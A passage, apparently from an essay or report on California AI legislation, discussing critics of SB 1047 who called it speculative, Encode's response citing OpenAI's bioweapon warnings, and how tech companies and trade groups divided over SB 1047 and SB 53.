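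Some opponents also argued that legislators should deal with present harms first. In *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said SB 1047 seemed "like science fiction" and that a more useful bill would address "specific near-term harms." Hanna could have made a similar argument. The argument is less convincing from the large technology companies, because several of them had lobbied against AB 2930, which addressed such harms.

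Encode answered the charge of speculation by quoting OpenAI, which had warned that its own models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Encode then asked whether its opponents thought the world had to experience a catastrophe before acting to prevent one. This is a good answer on bioweapons, but it gives less support to rules about loss of control.

Industry was split over the bills. A "host of tech companies" supported SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, and Anthropic supported SB 53. The trade associations limited their public criticism to the bills. OpenAI is the only company known to have challenged Encode's independence, which it did through subpoenas.
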